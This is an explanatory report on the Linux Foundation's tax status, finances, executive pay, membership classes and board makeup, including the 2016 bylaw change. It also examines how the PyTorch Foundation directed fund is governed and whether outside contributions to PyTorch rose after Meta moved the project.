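# The Linux Foundation's Funding, Membership and Corporate Governance

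## A trade association and where its money comes from

The Linux Foundation is a United States nonprofit corporation that hosts software projects for the companies and programmers who build them together. Most are open source, meaning their licenses let anyone read, use, change and share the code. The oldest is the Linux kernel, the part of the Linux operating system that manages a computer's hardware for the programs running on it. Others include Kubernetes, which runs applications across many servers, PyTorch, a library for building and training AI models, and the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools and data. In 2025 the foundation served nearly 1,500 project communities, according to Linuxiac's *The Linux Foundation Spent $8.4 Million on the Linux Kernel Project*.

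A project that joins gains a legal home that none of the companies competing around it owns. The foundation can hold the project's trademarks, sign contracts, receive money and employ staff on its behalf, which a loose group of programmers cannot easily do. The "Linux" trademark is an exception and belongs to Linus Torvalds, who started the kernel. In the Linux Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), board chair Nithya Ruff describes the purpose as a neutral home that protects open source from legal, governance and financial threats. The foundation also runs conferences, and its tax return for 2024, as extracted in Civic Intelligence's *The Linux Foundation*, lists 300 employees and 219 in-person events with over 70,000 attendees. Each project's maintainers have the authority to accept or reject changes to its code.

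The organization goes back to Open Source Development Labs, which a group of technology companies set up in 2000 to make Linux fit for business use. In 2007 it merged with the Free Standards Group, which wrote common standards so that a program built for one version of Linux would run on another. The merged organization was named the Linux Foundation. Its revenue that year was $7.5 million, according to The Information, a technology news outlet. By 2024 the revenue on its tax return was about thirty times as high.

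### Legal form and tax status

State law creates a nonprofit corporation, and federal law separately determines whether it owes income tax. Chung (2026) points out in *Frequently Asked Questions About Tax-Exempt Organizations* that people often confuse nonprofit status with tax exemption. A nonprofit becomes tax-exempt only by meeting the conditions of one of the more than thirty categories in the federal tax code.

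The Linux Foundation is a section 501(c)(6) organization, a category that covers business leagues, chambers of commerce and a few other bodies. The IRS, the federal tax agency, defines a business league as "an association of persons having some common business interest". Its purpose must be to promote that interest, and it may not carry on a regular business of a kind ordinarily run for profit. Trade associations are business leagues, so they must work to improve business conditions across a whole line of business, such as an industry, rather than perform services for particular persons. Companies that only market the same brand do not make up a line of business, so an association of one vendor's dealers would not qualify.

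A charity under section 501(c)(3), by contrast, must operate exclusively for purposes listed in the statute, which include education, science, religion and charity in the narrower sense, and the IRS does not allow it to operate for the benefit of private interests. A trade association may serve the common interests of its trade, even though those interests are private. An organization that improves shared software for the companies that sell and use it can therefore qualify under 501(c)(6) without showing that the general public is the main beneficiary.

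Neither kind of organization may let its net earnings go to a private shareholder or individual. Tax lawyers call such a transfer inurement, and the term applies to insiders. Private benefit is broader and includes benefits to outsiders, as the IRS explains in its guidance for charities. The Linux Foundation can therefore run a surplus and keep it, but cannot pay its members a dividend.

Donors to a charity can generally deduct their gifts from taxable income. Payments to a trade association don't qualify for a charitable deduction, although the IRS lets a company deduct them as a business expense if they are ordinary and necessary in its business. The foundation's lack of charity status may therefore matter little to a software company paying dues, but an individual who gives $100 out of goodwill can't deduct it.

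The two categories also differ in how much lobbying they allow. A charity may not make lobbying a substantial part of its activities, and it may not take part in election campaigns. A trade association may lobby on anything related to its purpose without risking its tax exemption, and may engage in some political activity, but its members cannot deduct the share of their dues that pays for lobbying. According to the IRS's *Proxy tax*, an association that fails to tell members what that share is must itself pay tax on that amount.

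An organization that wants the advantages of both categories can pair a trade association with a charity with a similar name. Chung gives the American Bar Association and the American Medical Association as examples. The Linux Foundation has a charity called LF Charities, whose projects include Tazama, an open platform for detecting payment fraud.

The Linux Foundation's *Amended and Restated Bylaws* (2024) establish it as an Oregon "nonprofit mutual benefit corporation". Such a corporation serves its members, unlike a public benefit corporation, which serves the public at large. The foundation's stated purposes are to promote, support, standardize and protect Linux and "other open source software and technologies". Members have no right to the corporation's assets, and a member that resigns gets no refund of its dues for the rest of the year. If the foundation dissolves, its board must give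 any assets left after paying debts to organizations that will further the same purposes. Members influence the foundation through votes and board seats, which depend on the class of membership they pay for.

### Income and spending

The Linux Foundation forecast revenue of $311.3 million and spending of $284.8 million for 2025. The table compares these figures with the forecast for the previous year in the Linux Foundation's *Annual Report 2024* (2024).

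| Millions of dollars | 2024 forecast | 2025 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Memberships and donations | 125.1 | 133.3 |
| Project services | 73.6 | 83.6 |
| Event sponsorship and registration | 54.5 | 58.6 |
| Training and certification | 36.1 | 29.6 |
| Other revenue | 2.9 | 6.2 |
| Total revenue | 292.2 | 311.3 |
| Project support | 193.7 | 181.9 |
| Training | 23.1 | 21.6 |
| Project infrastructure | 22.7 | 17.7 |
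| Event services | 15.2 | 16.8 |
| Corporate operations | 18.9 | 15.8 |
| Community tooling | 13.7 | 15.7 |
| Linux kernel project | 6.8 | 8.4 |
| International operations | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| Total spending | 299.7 | 284.8 |

Memberships and donations make up 43% of the 2025 revenue, and project services another 27%. Events and training together bring in 28%, from tickets, sponsorships, courses and exams. The membership figure combines dues to the foundation itself with dues to the funds it runs for single projects, so readers cannot tell how much money the central board is free to direct. Project support is the largest expense, at 64% of spending, and the financial summary does not split it by project or by type of cost.

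The foundation's tax return gives lower totals than its annual report. ProPublica's *The Linux Foundation*, a page in a public database of nonprofit returns, lists revenue of $220.7 million for 2024, expenses of $204.4 million and net assets of $144.6 million. The annual report for that year forecast $71 million more in revenue and $95 million more in spending, for a deficit of $7.5 million. The return shows a surplus of $16.4 million.

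The financial page of the annual report does not reconcile the two sets of figures. Part of the gap must come from timing, since the foundation published its forecast before the year was over and signed the return in November 2025. But a forecast made that late would not normally miss revenue by a quarter. The two documents may also cover different sets of entities. The return is for one corporation, whereas the foundation's auditors, according to Civic Intelligence, work on a consolidated basis, combining a parent with the bodies it controls. If the annual report also covers the wider group, its totals would be higher. This explanation is a guess, so it is safer not to mix the two sets of figures in one calculation.

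The return adds details that the annual report lacks. It classes only 3% of the 2024 revenue as contributions and 93.5% as income from program services, so nearly all of what members pay must count as payment for services rather than as gifts. Pay and benefits came to $92.4 million, or 45% of expenses, and conferences and meetings to $47.2 million. The foundation reported no grants to other organizations and spent its money on its own staff, events and contractors.

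The returns at ProPublica also show steady growth. Revenue rose from $23.1 million in 2013 to $61.1 million in 2016 and $124.5 million in 2019, dipped in 2020, and has risen every year since. The foundation's only deficit between 2013 and 2024 was a small one in 2018. Its net assets at the end of 2024 would have covered about eight and a half months of that year's expenses.

### The kernel's share of spending

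The Linux Foundation spends only a small share of its budget on Linux. In *Linux Foundation Drops Linux Spending to Historic Lows in 2024*, Lunduke objected that spending on Linux kept falling while revenue was approaching $300 million. The 2024 forecast for the kernel was $6.8 million, or 2.3% of spending. The next year, the kernel's budget rose by 24% to $8.4 million even though total planned spending fell by 5%, but its share was still only 3%.

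That percentage is little cause for alarm, because most kernel development is paid for by companies that employ the developers directly. LWN, a news site that covers the kernel closely, counted at least 195 employers behind version 6.15. Intel's staff wrote 12.0% of the changes, Google's 6.7%, Red Hat's 6.1% and AMD's 6.0%. With Linaro and SUSE added, six employers account for 39%. Developers working without an employer's backing wrote 6.4%, and LWN could not identify an employer for another 8.9%. According to Linuxiac, the foundation's own money goes to coordination, infrastructure and stewardship. The foundation also employs Torvalds, although the annual report does not show whether his pay falls under the kernel line.

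These counts are based on who wrote each change, and employers have an obvious reason to pay for changes that their own products need. The counts don't show whether anyone pays enough for the work that every company shares and none especially wants to fund, such as reviewing other people's code. About half of the changes in version 6.15 carried a reviewer's tag. So the employment figures rebut the claim that the kernel is severely short of money, but they don't show whether $8.4 million is enough for the shared work.

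The other half of the defense is that much of the money is earmarked. Companies pay it into directed funds, each with its own charter and a budget for named projects, and the foundation cannot simply move a fee paid for PyTorch to the kernel. This is true, but the annual report does not disclose how much of the revenue is restricted in this way. Even if all project support in 2025 was earmarked for something other than the kernel, the kernel would make up only about 8% of the remaining $102.9 million in spending, less than training, events or the foundation's own administration. The critics have mainly noticed that the foundation now does much more than support Linux, which its bylaws permit because they list "other open source software" beside Linux among its purposes.

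### Executive pay

The Information reported that the dozen or so top executives named in the foundation's 2022 return had a median compensation of roughly $705,000, up 52% from four years earlier. It compared this with a median of roughly $376,000 at the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia. Wikimedia's revenue that year was about $168 million, close to the Linux Foundation's $177 million. Critics quoted in the article's summary took the growth and the pay as signs that the foundation was losing touch with the egalitarian roots of open source.

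The 2024 return lists pay for twelve people. Their median, combining salary and other compensation as in the 2022 figure, was about $720,000, up 2% over two years in which revenue grew by 25%. The names on the list changed, so the comparison is loose, but the steep rise in pay seems to have stopped at a high level. Torvalds received $1.61 million and the executive director, Jim Zemlin, received $1.40 million, both far more than anyone else on the list.

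To set these sums, a committee of the board reviews the pay of the executive director and certain key employees against their performance and "comparable market salaries", according to Civic Intelligence's extract of the foundation's tax return. The result depends heavily on which market the committee uses for comparison. Wikimedia is similar in size and needs similar skills, but it is a charity funded largely by donations from the public, and its donors may well expect restraint. The Linux Foundation recruits from the technology companies that fund it, where senior people can earn much more.

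Civic Intelligence compares the Linux Foundation with other 501(c)(6) organizations, which are closer to it in legal form. Its top pay was higher than at 75% of its peers in the $100 million to $250 million band, which is high but not an outlier. That pay went to Torvalds, an engineer, rather than the person who manages the organization. Compensation of officers, directors and key employees came to $6.0 million in 2024, or 3% of expenses, so even halving it would free less than the kernel's annual budget. Zemlin also sits on the board, and the return lists no pay for the other directors, most of whom work for companies whose dues help pay these salaries.

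## Membership classes and the Linux Foundation's board

A company joins the Linux Foundation in one of three voting classes: Platinum, Gold or Silver. Nonprofits and government bodies may join only as Associates, who have no vote. The foundation's public joining page describes the benefits but lists no prices, which appear in the contracts that companies sign. A recent example is the foundation's *The x402 Foundation Directed Fund Participation Agreement*, the contract for a fund supporting the x402 payment standard, with a charter amended in May 2026.

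| Class | Annual dues | Seats on the board | Who fills them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $500,000 | Up to 20 | Each company appoints one director |
| Gold | $100,000 | 3 | Gold members, voting together |
| Silver | $5,000 to $20,000 | 1 | Silver members, voting together |
| Associate | Free | None | |
| At-large (not a membership class) | | Up to 5 | The board itself |

Silver dues depend on headcount. A company with fewer than 100 employees pays $5,000, one with 100 to 499 pays $10,000, one with 500 to 4,999 pays $15,000, and larger companies pay $20,000. The count includes parent, sister and subsidiary companies, so a ten-person subsidiary of a large group pays the top rate. The Linux Foundation's *Membership Agreement* (2020) listed the same dues, as did a January 2016 report by Softpedia, a technology news site. The dues have stayed level for a decade, so inflation has made membership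 cheaper in real terms.

Members also get training. In 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's education page, a Platinum member receives up to 100 vouchers and a Gold member up to 50. Each voucher gives one employee a year of online courses with up to two certifications, or half off a course with an instructor. Silver members get ten half-price coupons. All members can use an online portal to track known security flaws in the software they depend on and their staff's contributions to projects. A Platinum member pays $400,000 more than a Gold member, mainly for a guaranteed seat on the board. If the extra money bought only the 50 additional vouchers, each would cost $8,000.

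Membership in any class also makes a company eligible to join a directed fund, which charges its own dues. A company that cares about only one project can join the foundation as a Silver member and spend the rest of its money on that project's fund. The Linux Foundation's 2025 annual report lists Amazon Web Services, Apple and Nvidia as Silver members, possibly for this reason. At their size, each owes $20,000 a year in foundation dues, compared with the $500,000 Google pays as a Platinum member.

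### How the board is made up

The Linux Foundation's bylaws of 7 March 2024 let each Platinum member appoint one director, up to a total of 20. Any further Platinum members would wait for a seat in the order they joined. In the Gold and Silver elections, each member has one vote and may nominate one of its own employees, officers or directors. Gold, Silver and at-large directors serve two-year terms and can serve any number of terms.

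At full size, the board has 29 directors. Paying companies fill 24 seats, or 83%, and Platinum members alone fill 20, or 69%. Most decisions need only a majority of the directors at a meeting, if at least half of those in office attend. The Platinum directors could therefore win any ordinary vote if they all agreed. They could also remove an at-large director without giving a reason, because that takes two-thirds of the directors in office, which is 20 on a full board. But each company has only a small share of the votes, and many Platinum members compete with one another.

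One at-large seat goes to a representative of the Technical Advisory Board, a group of ten kernel developers who advise the foundation. Kernel contributors elect half of its members each year. According to the open source news site FOSS Force (2025), to vote or stand in the 2025 election, a person needed to be credited with work such as writing, testing or reviewing on at least three changes in a released kernel, dated 2024 or later. Of the 1,054 registered voters, 265 (25%) cast ballots (Ojeda, *2025 LF Technical Advisory Board election*, 2025).

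The chair of the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board (TAB) sits on the Foundation's board, according to *TAB AMA* (2024), the TAB's slides for kernel developers, although the Foundation's board formally appoints the representative "with the advice of the TAB". The TAB also helps organize a yearly kernel conference and advised on setting up a numbering system for the kernel's security flaws. It has no authority over the kernel's maintainers, and the slides describe its influence as "simply the pooled influence of its members".

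### What members can and cannot decide

Members vote only where the bylaws or the articles of incorporation expressly require it. In practice, they vote mostly to elect their own class's directors, whom they can also remove. They have no vote on the budget or their dues. A majority of the directors in office can dissolve the foundation without the members' approval.

The same majority can amend the bylaws, but if an amendment would "reduce or eliminate" a class's right to vote, that class gets a vote on the change. The wording leaves some doubt about whether this protection would apply if, for example, the board cut the Gold seats from three to two, because Gold members would still vote, but for fewer directors.

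The board can expel a member for any reason by a majority of the directors in office. It must give the member at least 15 days' notice, its reasons and a chance to respond. Under the bylaws, no court shall review the decision.

These limits matter most to Gold and Silver members. Platinum companies have little need for a members' vote, since their own appointees make up most of the board that holds these powers. But the law requires every director, including these appointees, to act in good faith and in a way they reasonably believe to be "in the best interests of the corporation", meaning the Linux Foundation and not the director's employer.

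It is hard to know how much difference that duty makes in practice. A Platinum company can replace its director at any time by written notice, and a director who leaves the company loses the seat at once. So a director who votes against the employer's wishes may not stay on the board for long. The bylaws set out a procedure for deals between the foundation and a company in which a director has a material interest or serves as an officer or director. Such a deal is safe from challenge on that ground if it is fair, or if the members or a majority of the directors with no stake in it approve it after full disclosure. Members' votes that the interested director controls may be counted. The procedure does not mention ordinary employees, who can also hold board seats, but the board may adopt stricter rules.

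The executive director, Zemlin, runs the foundation under the board's supervision, and the board can remove him. No single member employs him, because a candidate for the post may not be an employee, officer or director of a member company or of a company in the same ownership group.

### Companies with the same owner

The bylaws limit how many board seats a corporate group can gain by enrolling several of its companies. They treat companies as one "Control Group" when one owns more than half of another's voting shares, or when the same parent owns more than half of each. No more than two people who work for a Control Group, including paid consultants, may be directors at the same time, and no more than one may come from the same membership class.

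IBM owns Red Hat, so the two belong to one Control Group and cannot each have a Platinum director. In February 2026 the Linux Foundation listed "IBM/Red Hat" as a single Platinum member, and the board has a director from Red Hat but none from IBM. IBM could still gain a second director if one of its companies won a Gold or Silver election, or if the board appointed an IBM employee as an at-large director.

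GitHub, which Microsoft owns, is a Silver member, and the Linux Foundation announced the election of GitHub employee Stormy Peters as Silver director. Peters could serve alongside a Platinum director from Microsoft because the two came from different membership classes. However, the rule applies only to majority ownership, so a company with 40% of another's shares could also be a separate Platinum member.

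### Who sits on the board

The 2025 annual report lists 23 directors. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Huawei each have a director through their Platinum memberships. According to the Linux Foundation's leadership page and its February announcement, Google's director manages its open source office, Meta's is a software engineer, Microsoft's is a lawyer, and Huawei's is its chief architect for open software.

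The report also lists Sachin Katti with OpenAI as his employer, but he probably didn't hold a seat for OpenAI. Katti was Intel's chief technology and AI officer until he left for OpenAI in November 2025 (Bloomberg, *Intel AI Chief Leaves for OpenAI After Less Than a Year*, 2025). Intel is a Platinum member. The same report lists OpenAI as a Silver member, and a GitLab executive held the only Silver seat. The most likely explanation is that Katti was Intel's director and the foundation updated his employer on the list. Under the bylaws, he would have lost an Intel seat when he left the company. In June 2026, the foundation's leadership page listed Melissa Evers of Intel as a director and nobody from OpenAI.

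Intel also employs Dan Williams, a kernel developer who appears on both lists. He sits on the Technical Advisory Board, so he probably holds its at-large seat. If so, Intel has reached the limit of two directors for one Control Group, and its second seat comes from kernel developers rather than from its dues.

Counting Katti's seat as Intel's, the 2025 list has 13 Platinum directors, three Gold and one Silver. Erica Brescia, Eileen Evans and Frank Fanzilli are listed as at-large directors. The remaining names are Williams, Ruff and Zemlin. If Williams and Ruff are also at-large directors, they fill the last two of the five at-large seats. The bylaws don't reserve a seat for the executive director, so Zemlin may be on the list without a vote. That would leave 22 voting directors, 13 of whom (59%) represent Platinum members.

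The Linux Foundation announced that its Gold members re-elected the director from Panasonic and elected one from Toshiba in February 2026. The third Gold director works for Renesas, a Japanese chipmaker, so all three now come from Japanese companies.

Google and the 12 other Platinum members that the foundation named that month would owe a total of $6.5 million a year in dues, about 5% of the $133.3 million that the foundation expected from memberships and donations in 2025. These dues earn the companies most of the votes, but the companies pay more through directed funds. Google alone belongs to 39 foundations under the Linux Foundation.

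The Platinum class has also changed since 2016, when Softpedia listed nine members. Hewlett Packard Enterprise has moved down to Silver, and Ericsson, Google, Hitachi, Meta and Microsoft have joined the other eight. Seven of the 20 Platinum seats are free, so the largest Silver members could have a director if they chose to pay for one.

### The 2016 change

Until January 2016, individuals who paid $99 a year together elected two directors to the board, while Platinum companies had ten seats, Gold companies three and Silver companies one. Karen Sandler planned to run for one of the individual seats. She was executive director of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that provides legal services to free software projects. In *I’m Running for the Linux Foundation Board of Directors* (2016), she wrote that most trade associations had no seats for individuals, and that the Foundation's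 gave the companies in control a direct way to hear from the community.

The board removed individual members' right to elect directors. The new bylaws still allowed at-large directors but did not require any. The foundation renamed its individual members "supporters", who could keep paying but could not vote. It made no official announcement, according to Linux Magazine's *Linux Foundation Eliminates Individual Membership*. The change became widely known when Matthew Garrett, a Linux developer, compared the old and new bylaws on his blog.

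Garrett objected that the foundation had quietly dropped community representation. In a passage that LWN quoted, he pointed out that it had done so shortly after Sandler announced her candidacy. Datamation's *Is the Linux community under-represented in the Linux Foundation?* reported that he suspected the board wanted to keep her out because of her interest in license enforcement. The kernel's license requires anyone who distributes a modified version to make the source code available on the same terms. Many of the foundation's members sell products containing Linux and can face legal claims if they fail to do this.

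The evidence for this motive is mostly the timing. Sandler herself would not directly link her candidacy to the change. She said the foundation had always been clear that its funders controlled the board, according to Network World's *Why did Linux Foundation cut independent board seats*. Grant Likely, then the kernel developers' director, defended the decision in a comment on LWN's *The Linux Foundation changes its bylaws* (2016). He wrote that the change had been under discussion for years and that the individual class "was not functioning well as representation of individual developers". Sandler's candidacy may have prompted the board to act on an old plan.

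Zemlin replied on the Linux Foundation's website that the board's structure had not changed, and that it had the same directors and the same ratio of corporate to community directors. The board had voted to keep Larry Augustin and Bdale Garbee as at-large directors, and kernel developers would continue to appoint one of their own. He said the new way of recruiting community directors was in line with that of other leading organizations, and that the board might later add people from other communities. He also condemned the personal and often sexist attacks on Sandler that had followed the news.

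Zemlin's reply was accurate about who sat on the board, but Garrett's complaint was about who chose them. Softpedia's *The Executive Director of LF wrote a lengthy response* noted that Zemlin had not really answered it. Linux Magazine's *The Linux Foundation Announces a New Board of Directors* reported that Brescia, then chief operating officer of the software company Bitnami, and Ruff, then head of Western Digital's open source office, replaced Augustin and Garbee in November 2016. Under the old rules, individual members would have had a say in who took those seats.

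Four years after the change, FOSS Force (2020) wrote that the foundation had "no community representation in its governance whatsoever". Kernel developers do have a board seat, which the current bylaws guarantee as long as the Technical Advisory Board remains affiliated with the foundation. But that seat existed before the change, so it does not replace the two that individuals lost.

The board selects the other at-large directors, and they answer to no group of voters outside it. They need not work for a member company, which can make them more independent than a Platinum director. Evans used to run Hewlett Packard's open source office, and Fanzilli was chief information officer of an investment bank. People who use Linux, or who write code only for other projects such as Kubernetes or PyTorch, have no vote for any director. The board could remove even the kernel developers' seat by amending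 the bylaws, because only the Platinum, Gold and Silver classes have a right to vote on amendments that would take away their say.

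## How a project fund is governed: the PyTorch Foundation

The PyTorch Foundation is a directed fund, a pool of money with its own charter, budget and governing board. Despite its name, it is not a separate corporation. Companies join by signing the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Participation Agreement*.

The Linux Foundation holds the fund's money and has "final authority" over its use. The governing board, which consists mostly of members' representatives, approves the annual budget. It cannot commit more than the fund has raised, and it can carry unspent money into the next year. The trademarks belong to the Linux Foundation or to LF Projects LLC, an affiliated company that provides a legal entity for individual projects. The maintainers decide what goes into the code.

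Nobody owns all of that code, because contributors keep the copyright in what they write. They release it under an open source license, so a company that disliked the project's direction could develop its own version, but it could not simply call the result PyTorch.

### PyTorch and its move from Meta

PyTorch is a library for building neural networks, the kind of program behind most current AI systems. A network can contain billions of adjustable numbers. The developer describes the network's structure, and PyTorch uses graphics chips or other fast hardware to calculate how each number should change to reduce the network's errors. Meta, then called Facebook, released PyTorch in 2017. *Igniting Innovation*, a study by business school researchers Yue and Nagle (2025), reports that almost 70% of machine learning papers with published code use it.

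Meta's managers controlled PyTorch's direction until 2022, and its employees wrote about 71% of the changes to the project up to 2024. After more than two years of private talks, Meta moved PyTorch to the Linux Foundation in September 2022 to attract code and money from other companies. Meta promised neutral branding and "a clear separation between the business and technical governance of PyTorch" in *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation to Accelerate Progress in AI Research* (2022). AMD, Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia joined Meta on the first governing board.

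The fund has since taken in other projects. According to *Building the Open Intelligence Layer* (Simpson, 2026), by December 2026 the fund also hosted DeepSpeed, Ray, Helion, Safetensors and vLLM, which runs language models efficiently.

### Dues and seats

The current charter dates from 1 January 2026 and sets up four membership classes.

| Class | Annual dues | Seats on the governing board | Who fills them |
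|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000 | 1 per member | Each member appoints one person |
| Gold | $150,000 | 1 per 3 members | The sitting board, from members' nominees |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000 | 1 per 10 members, up to 3 | The sitting board, from members' nominees |
| Associate (nonprofits) | Free | 1 at most | The sitting board, if it wants one |
| Technical Advisory Council (not a membership class) | | 1 | The council, by electing its chair |

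The charter rounds down the number of Gold and Silver seats, but each class gets at least one seat if it has any members. Silver dues start at $5,000 for a company with fewer than 50 employees and reach $75,000 at 5,000 employees. Platinum members commit to two years of dues, a total of $700,000. Members pay these dues in addition to the Linux Foundation's own dues.

Gold and Silver members elect their own directors to the Linux Foundation's board. At the PyTorch Foundation, they can only nominate employees, and the sitting board chooses among the nominees. Platinum members will usually hold most of the votes on that board, so the smaller members' representatives depend on the largest members for their seats.

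The number of Platinum seats has no limit, and each new Platinum member dilutes the votes of the others. The board may exclude companies only on reasonable grounds that it applies equally to all, so existing members cannot turn away a rival merely because it competes with them. In September 2026, Alibaba Cloud and the chip maker Cambricon joined as Platinum members and Ant Group joined as a Gold member (Lagonsin, 2026, *Alibaba Cloud, Cambricon join PyTorch Foundation board*). The PyTorch Foundation (2026) announced another Platinum member, the cloud company Nebius, in October.

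The board must meet at least twice a year. Its meetings are private unless a majority of the board decides otherwise. The chair or any two board members can call a special meeting with 36 hours' notice, and the board can also act by written consent without meeting.

### A worked example

Suppose the fund has 10 Platinum members, 7 Gold members and 25 Silver members, and each Silver member has 100 to 499 employees and pays $25,000. The board has chosen not to seat an Associate representative.

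| | Members | Total dues | Seats | Dues per seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum | 10 | $3,500,000 | 10 | $350,000 |
| Gold | 7 | $1,050,000 | 2 | $525,000 |
| Silver | 25 | $625,000 | 2 | $312,500 |
| Technical Advisory Council | | | 1 | |
| Total | 42 | $5,175,000 | 15 | |

Platinum members hold 10 of the 15 seats, exactly the two-thirds needed to amend the charter, but the Linux Foundation must also approve any amendment. Gold members pay the most per seat and do not choose who fills it. Even with nine members, which would leave no fraction of a seat unused, the Gold class would pay $450,000 per seat.

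The count of 15 assumes that the Technical Advisory Council's representative can vote, which the charter leaves unclear. The charter lists the representative as a board member and gives each board representative one vote. But it omits the representative from its list of people who may attend board meetings, and a later sentence mentions only Platinum, Gold and Silver representatives as having one vote each. If the council's representative can't vote, the Platinum members would hold 10 of 14 votes, or 71%.

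The Linux Foundation charges the fund an administrative fee for accounting, membership records and similar work. The fee is 9% of the first $1 million the fund receives each year and 6% of the rest. In the example, the fee is $90,000 plus $250,500, or $340,500, which leaves about $4.83 million for the board to budget.

### How the charter has changed

Under its original charter, the PyTorch Foundation (2022) had two classes of paying members, Premier and General, and no Technical Advisory Council. The charter also gave Meta extra votes. For the first year, Meta had 1.2 times as many votes as all the other board members combined, or about 55% of the total, and could win any ordinary vote alone. For a year from September 2024 it had 0.8 times as many, or about 44%, which was less than a majority but enough to block an amendment. Since September 2025 Meta has had one vote, like every other board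 member.

The charter set no special weight for Meta's vote from September 2023 to September 2024. Read literally, it cut Meta to a single vote for that year and then raised its share to 44%, which was probably a drafting mistake.

In February 2025, the PyTorch Foundation added the council and opened the fund to more projects (PyTorch Foundation, 2025). Premier membership became Platinum in an October 2025 amendment, and the current charter replaces General membership with separate Gold and Silver classes.

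### Business decisions and technical decisions

Under the charter, the governing board takes no part in the technical management of PyTorch or any other project in the fund. It cannot change the license, the rules for contributing, or how people become or stop being maintainers. The aim is that no person or company should be able to "buy their way into" the project's technical guidance, according to the governance rules PyTorch published for version 2.1 of the library.

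The charter makes one large exception by letting four-fifths of the governing board remove or replace PyTorch's lead maintainer without having to give a reason. The lead maintainer settles disputes that the other senior maintainers cannot, and confirms and removes those maintainers. By installing a new lead, the board could indirectly change a group it is not supposed to interfere with.

In the example above, removing the lead maintainer would take 12 of the 15 votes. The Platinum members would need two votes besides their own, and any four representatives could block the removal. Because competing companies sit on the board, such a majority would be hard to assemble unless the lead maintainer had alienated almost everyone.

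Under the maintainers' own procedure, 75% of the core maintainers can remove the lead and then elect a successor. Neither document covers what happens if the board and the maintainers disagree. For example, the maintainers might try to re-elect a lead whom the board had removed.

The budget gives the board a more ordinary form of influence. PyTorch depends on automated tests that check each proposed change, and these need a lot of computing hardware. The PyTorch Foundation's guide for new members describes two working groups that manage the testing system and extend it to more cloud providers. Both consist of representatives of Premier (now Platinum) members. Maintainers can hardly promise that PyTorch will run on a particular chip without machines to test it on. Linux Foundation staff told Yue and Nagle that support for various chips was among the concerns that came before the governing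 board.

The same guide lists the chance to "influence technical priorities, approaches, and code" among the benefits of membership. This is hard to reconcile with the maintainers' rules, but it may be exaggerated, since the guide is meant to recruit members.

Members take part formally in technical matters through the Technical Advisory Council. Each Platinum member appoints one voting representative, as does each project with a seat on the council. Gold members get one representative for every three Gold companies, and on this council they choose the person themselves. Silver members can only observe. The council coordinates the projects and recommends how to divide resources among them, but it does not approve changes to PyTorch's code. It can give another project a seat by a two-thirds vote, with the governing board's approval and the project's consent.

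The council is also less independent of the members than its name suggests. The PyTorch Foundation's August 2025 roster has 13 people, all from companies, including a chair from Lightning AI and a vice chair from Intel. In the example, if all six projects had a seat, the council would have 18 voting members, and Platinum companies would appoint 10 of them. Voting together, those 10 could elect the chair, who also sits on the governing board. The Platinum companies would then have filled 11 of the board's 15 seats, one short of the number needed to remove the lead maintainer.

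### Who runs the code

PyTorch's maintainers work in a hierarchy, which they define themselves. Anyone may propose a change. Module maintainers review and approve changes to one part of the library, such as its support for AMD's chips. Core maintainers set the overall direction and can overrule module maintainers. If the core maintainers cannot agree, the lead core maintainer decides.

Individuals keep these positions when they change employers, and there are no term limits. Candidates earn them through contributions and reviews. Paying dues allowed AMD to put Jeff Daily on the council as its representative, but not to make him a maintainer. The council's August 2025 roster described him as a trusted contributor who had not become a maintainer. The list that PyTorch (2026) updated in June names him as a maintainer for AMD's chips.

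Soumith Chintala, who founded PyTorch at Meta, was its lead maintainer until 2026. Chintala (2025) announced in *Leaving Meta and PyTorch* that he was leaving both. The core maintainers met on 2 May 2026 and voted for Alban Desmaison to succeed him, according to PyTorch's *Lead Core Maintainer Change*. The announcement mentions no vote by the governing board. The succession shows that the maintainers choose their own leader when the incumbent leaves willingly, but not what would happen in a conflict with the board.

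Desmaison's job is separate from that of Mark Collier, who took charge of the fund as a Linux Foundation employee. Collier announced his appointment in February in *Stewardship, Not Ownership* (2026). The maintainers work more openly than the board. They publish minutes of their core meetings, which cover technical plans, new maintainers and disputes (PyTorch, *Core Maintainer Meeting Aug 15th, 2025*, 2025).

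Companies still influence the code through the people they employ. For years after Meta gave up PyTorch, only its employees could complete the final step of accepting a change, because Meta ran its own services on the latest version of the code and kept a master copy on its internal systems. Yue and Nagle noted that this was still the case in July 2024. The charter did not give Meta this power, and the governing board could not easily have removed it by a vote.

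### Did other companies contribute more after the move?

Meta hoped that other companies would invest more in PyTorch once it no longer controlled the project. Yue and Nagle tested whether this happened, using the public record of changes to PyTorch's code from April 2020 to September 2023. They identified 4,138 contributors, including 1,402 from Meta, 265 from chip makers and 304 from other companies. They measured each person's chance of contributing in a given month. They compared the period before April 2022 with the year after the move, and treated the months between as a transition because some companies already knew of the plan.

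The researchers report that participation rose by about 25% among outside companies and 47% among chip makers, but their estimates imply larger increases. The monthly chance that an outside company's employee contributed rose from 11.2% to 15.0%, or by about 35%. For chip makers' employees, it roughly doubled, from 9.9% to 20.2%. The published percentages are lower partly because the researchers divided by the level after the move instead of before it.

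In the year after the move, the increase for chip makers was statistically significant when measured against contributors with no known company, but the increase for outside companies as a whole was not. Employees of app developers and cloud providers contributed slightly less than before. Meta's participation rose during the transition and then fell back to about its earlier level. The total number of contributors hardly grew.

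Yue and Nagle explain the pattern by what each kind of company had to lose. A chip maker has to write code to make PyTorch work on its hardware, and that investment loses value if the project drops support for the chip. An app developer uses the same features as everyone else and faces less risk. Chip makers would therefore gain the most from an end to Meta's control.

Demand for AI also surged after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, which could have produced the same result. To check, the researchers looked at TensorFlow, a competing library that Google still controlled. Chip makers' contributions there did not rise relative to those of other companies. This makes a general AI boom a less likely explanation, but it does not rule out a cause specific to PyTorch, such as its growing lead over TensorFlow.

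The study has other limits. The move affected every PyTorch contributor at once, so there was no unaffected group within the project to compare with. The rise among chip makers began in the transition months, before most companies could have known about the move. Nagle's research lab receives money from the Linux Foundation, although the paper states that the foundation had no role in the design or analysis.

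Under the original charter, Meta held a majority of the governing board's votes until 14 September 2023, almost exactly when the study's data end. The study therefore cannot show how companies behaved after Meta lost control of the board. At most, it shows how they responded to a promise that Meta would lose control, and to the transfer of the trademarks and money to a neutral owner.

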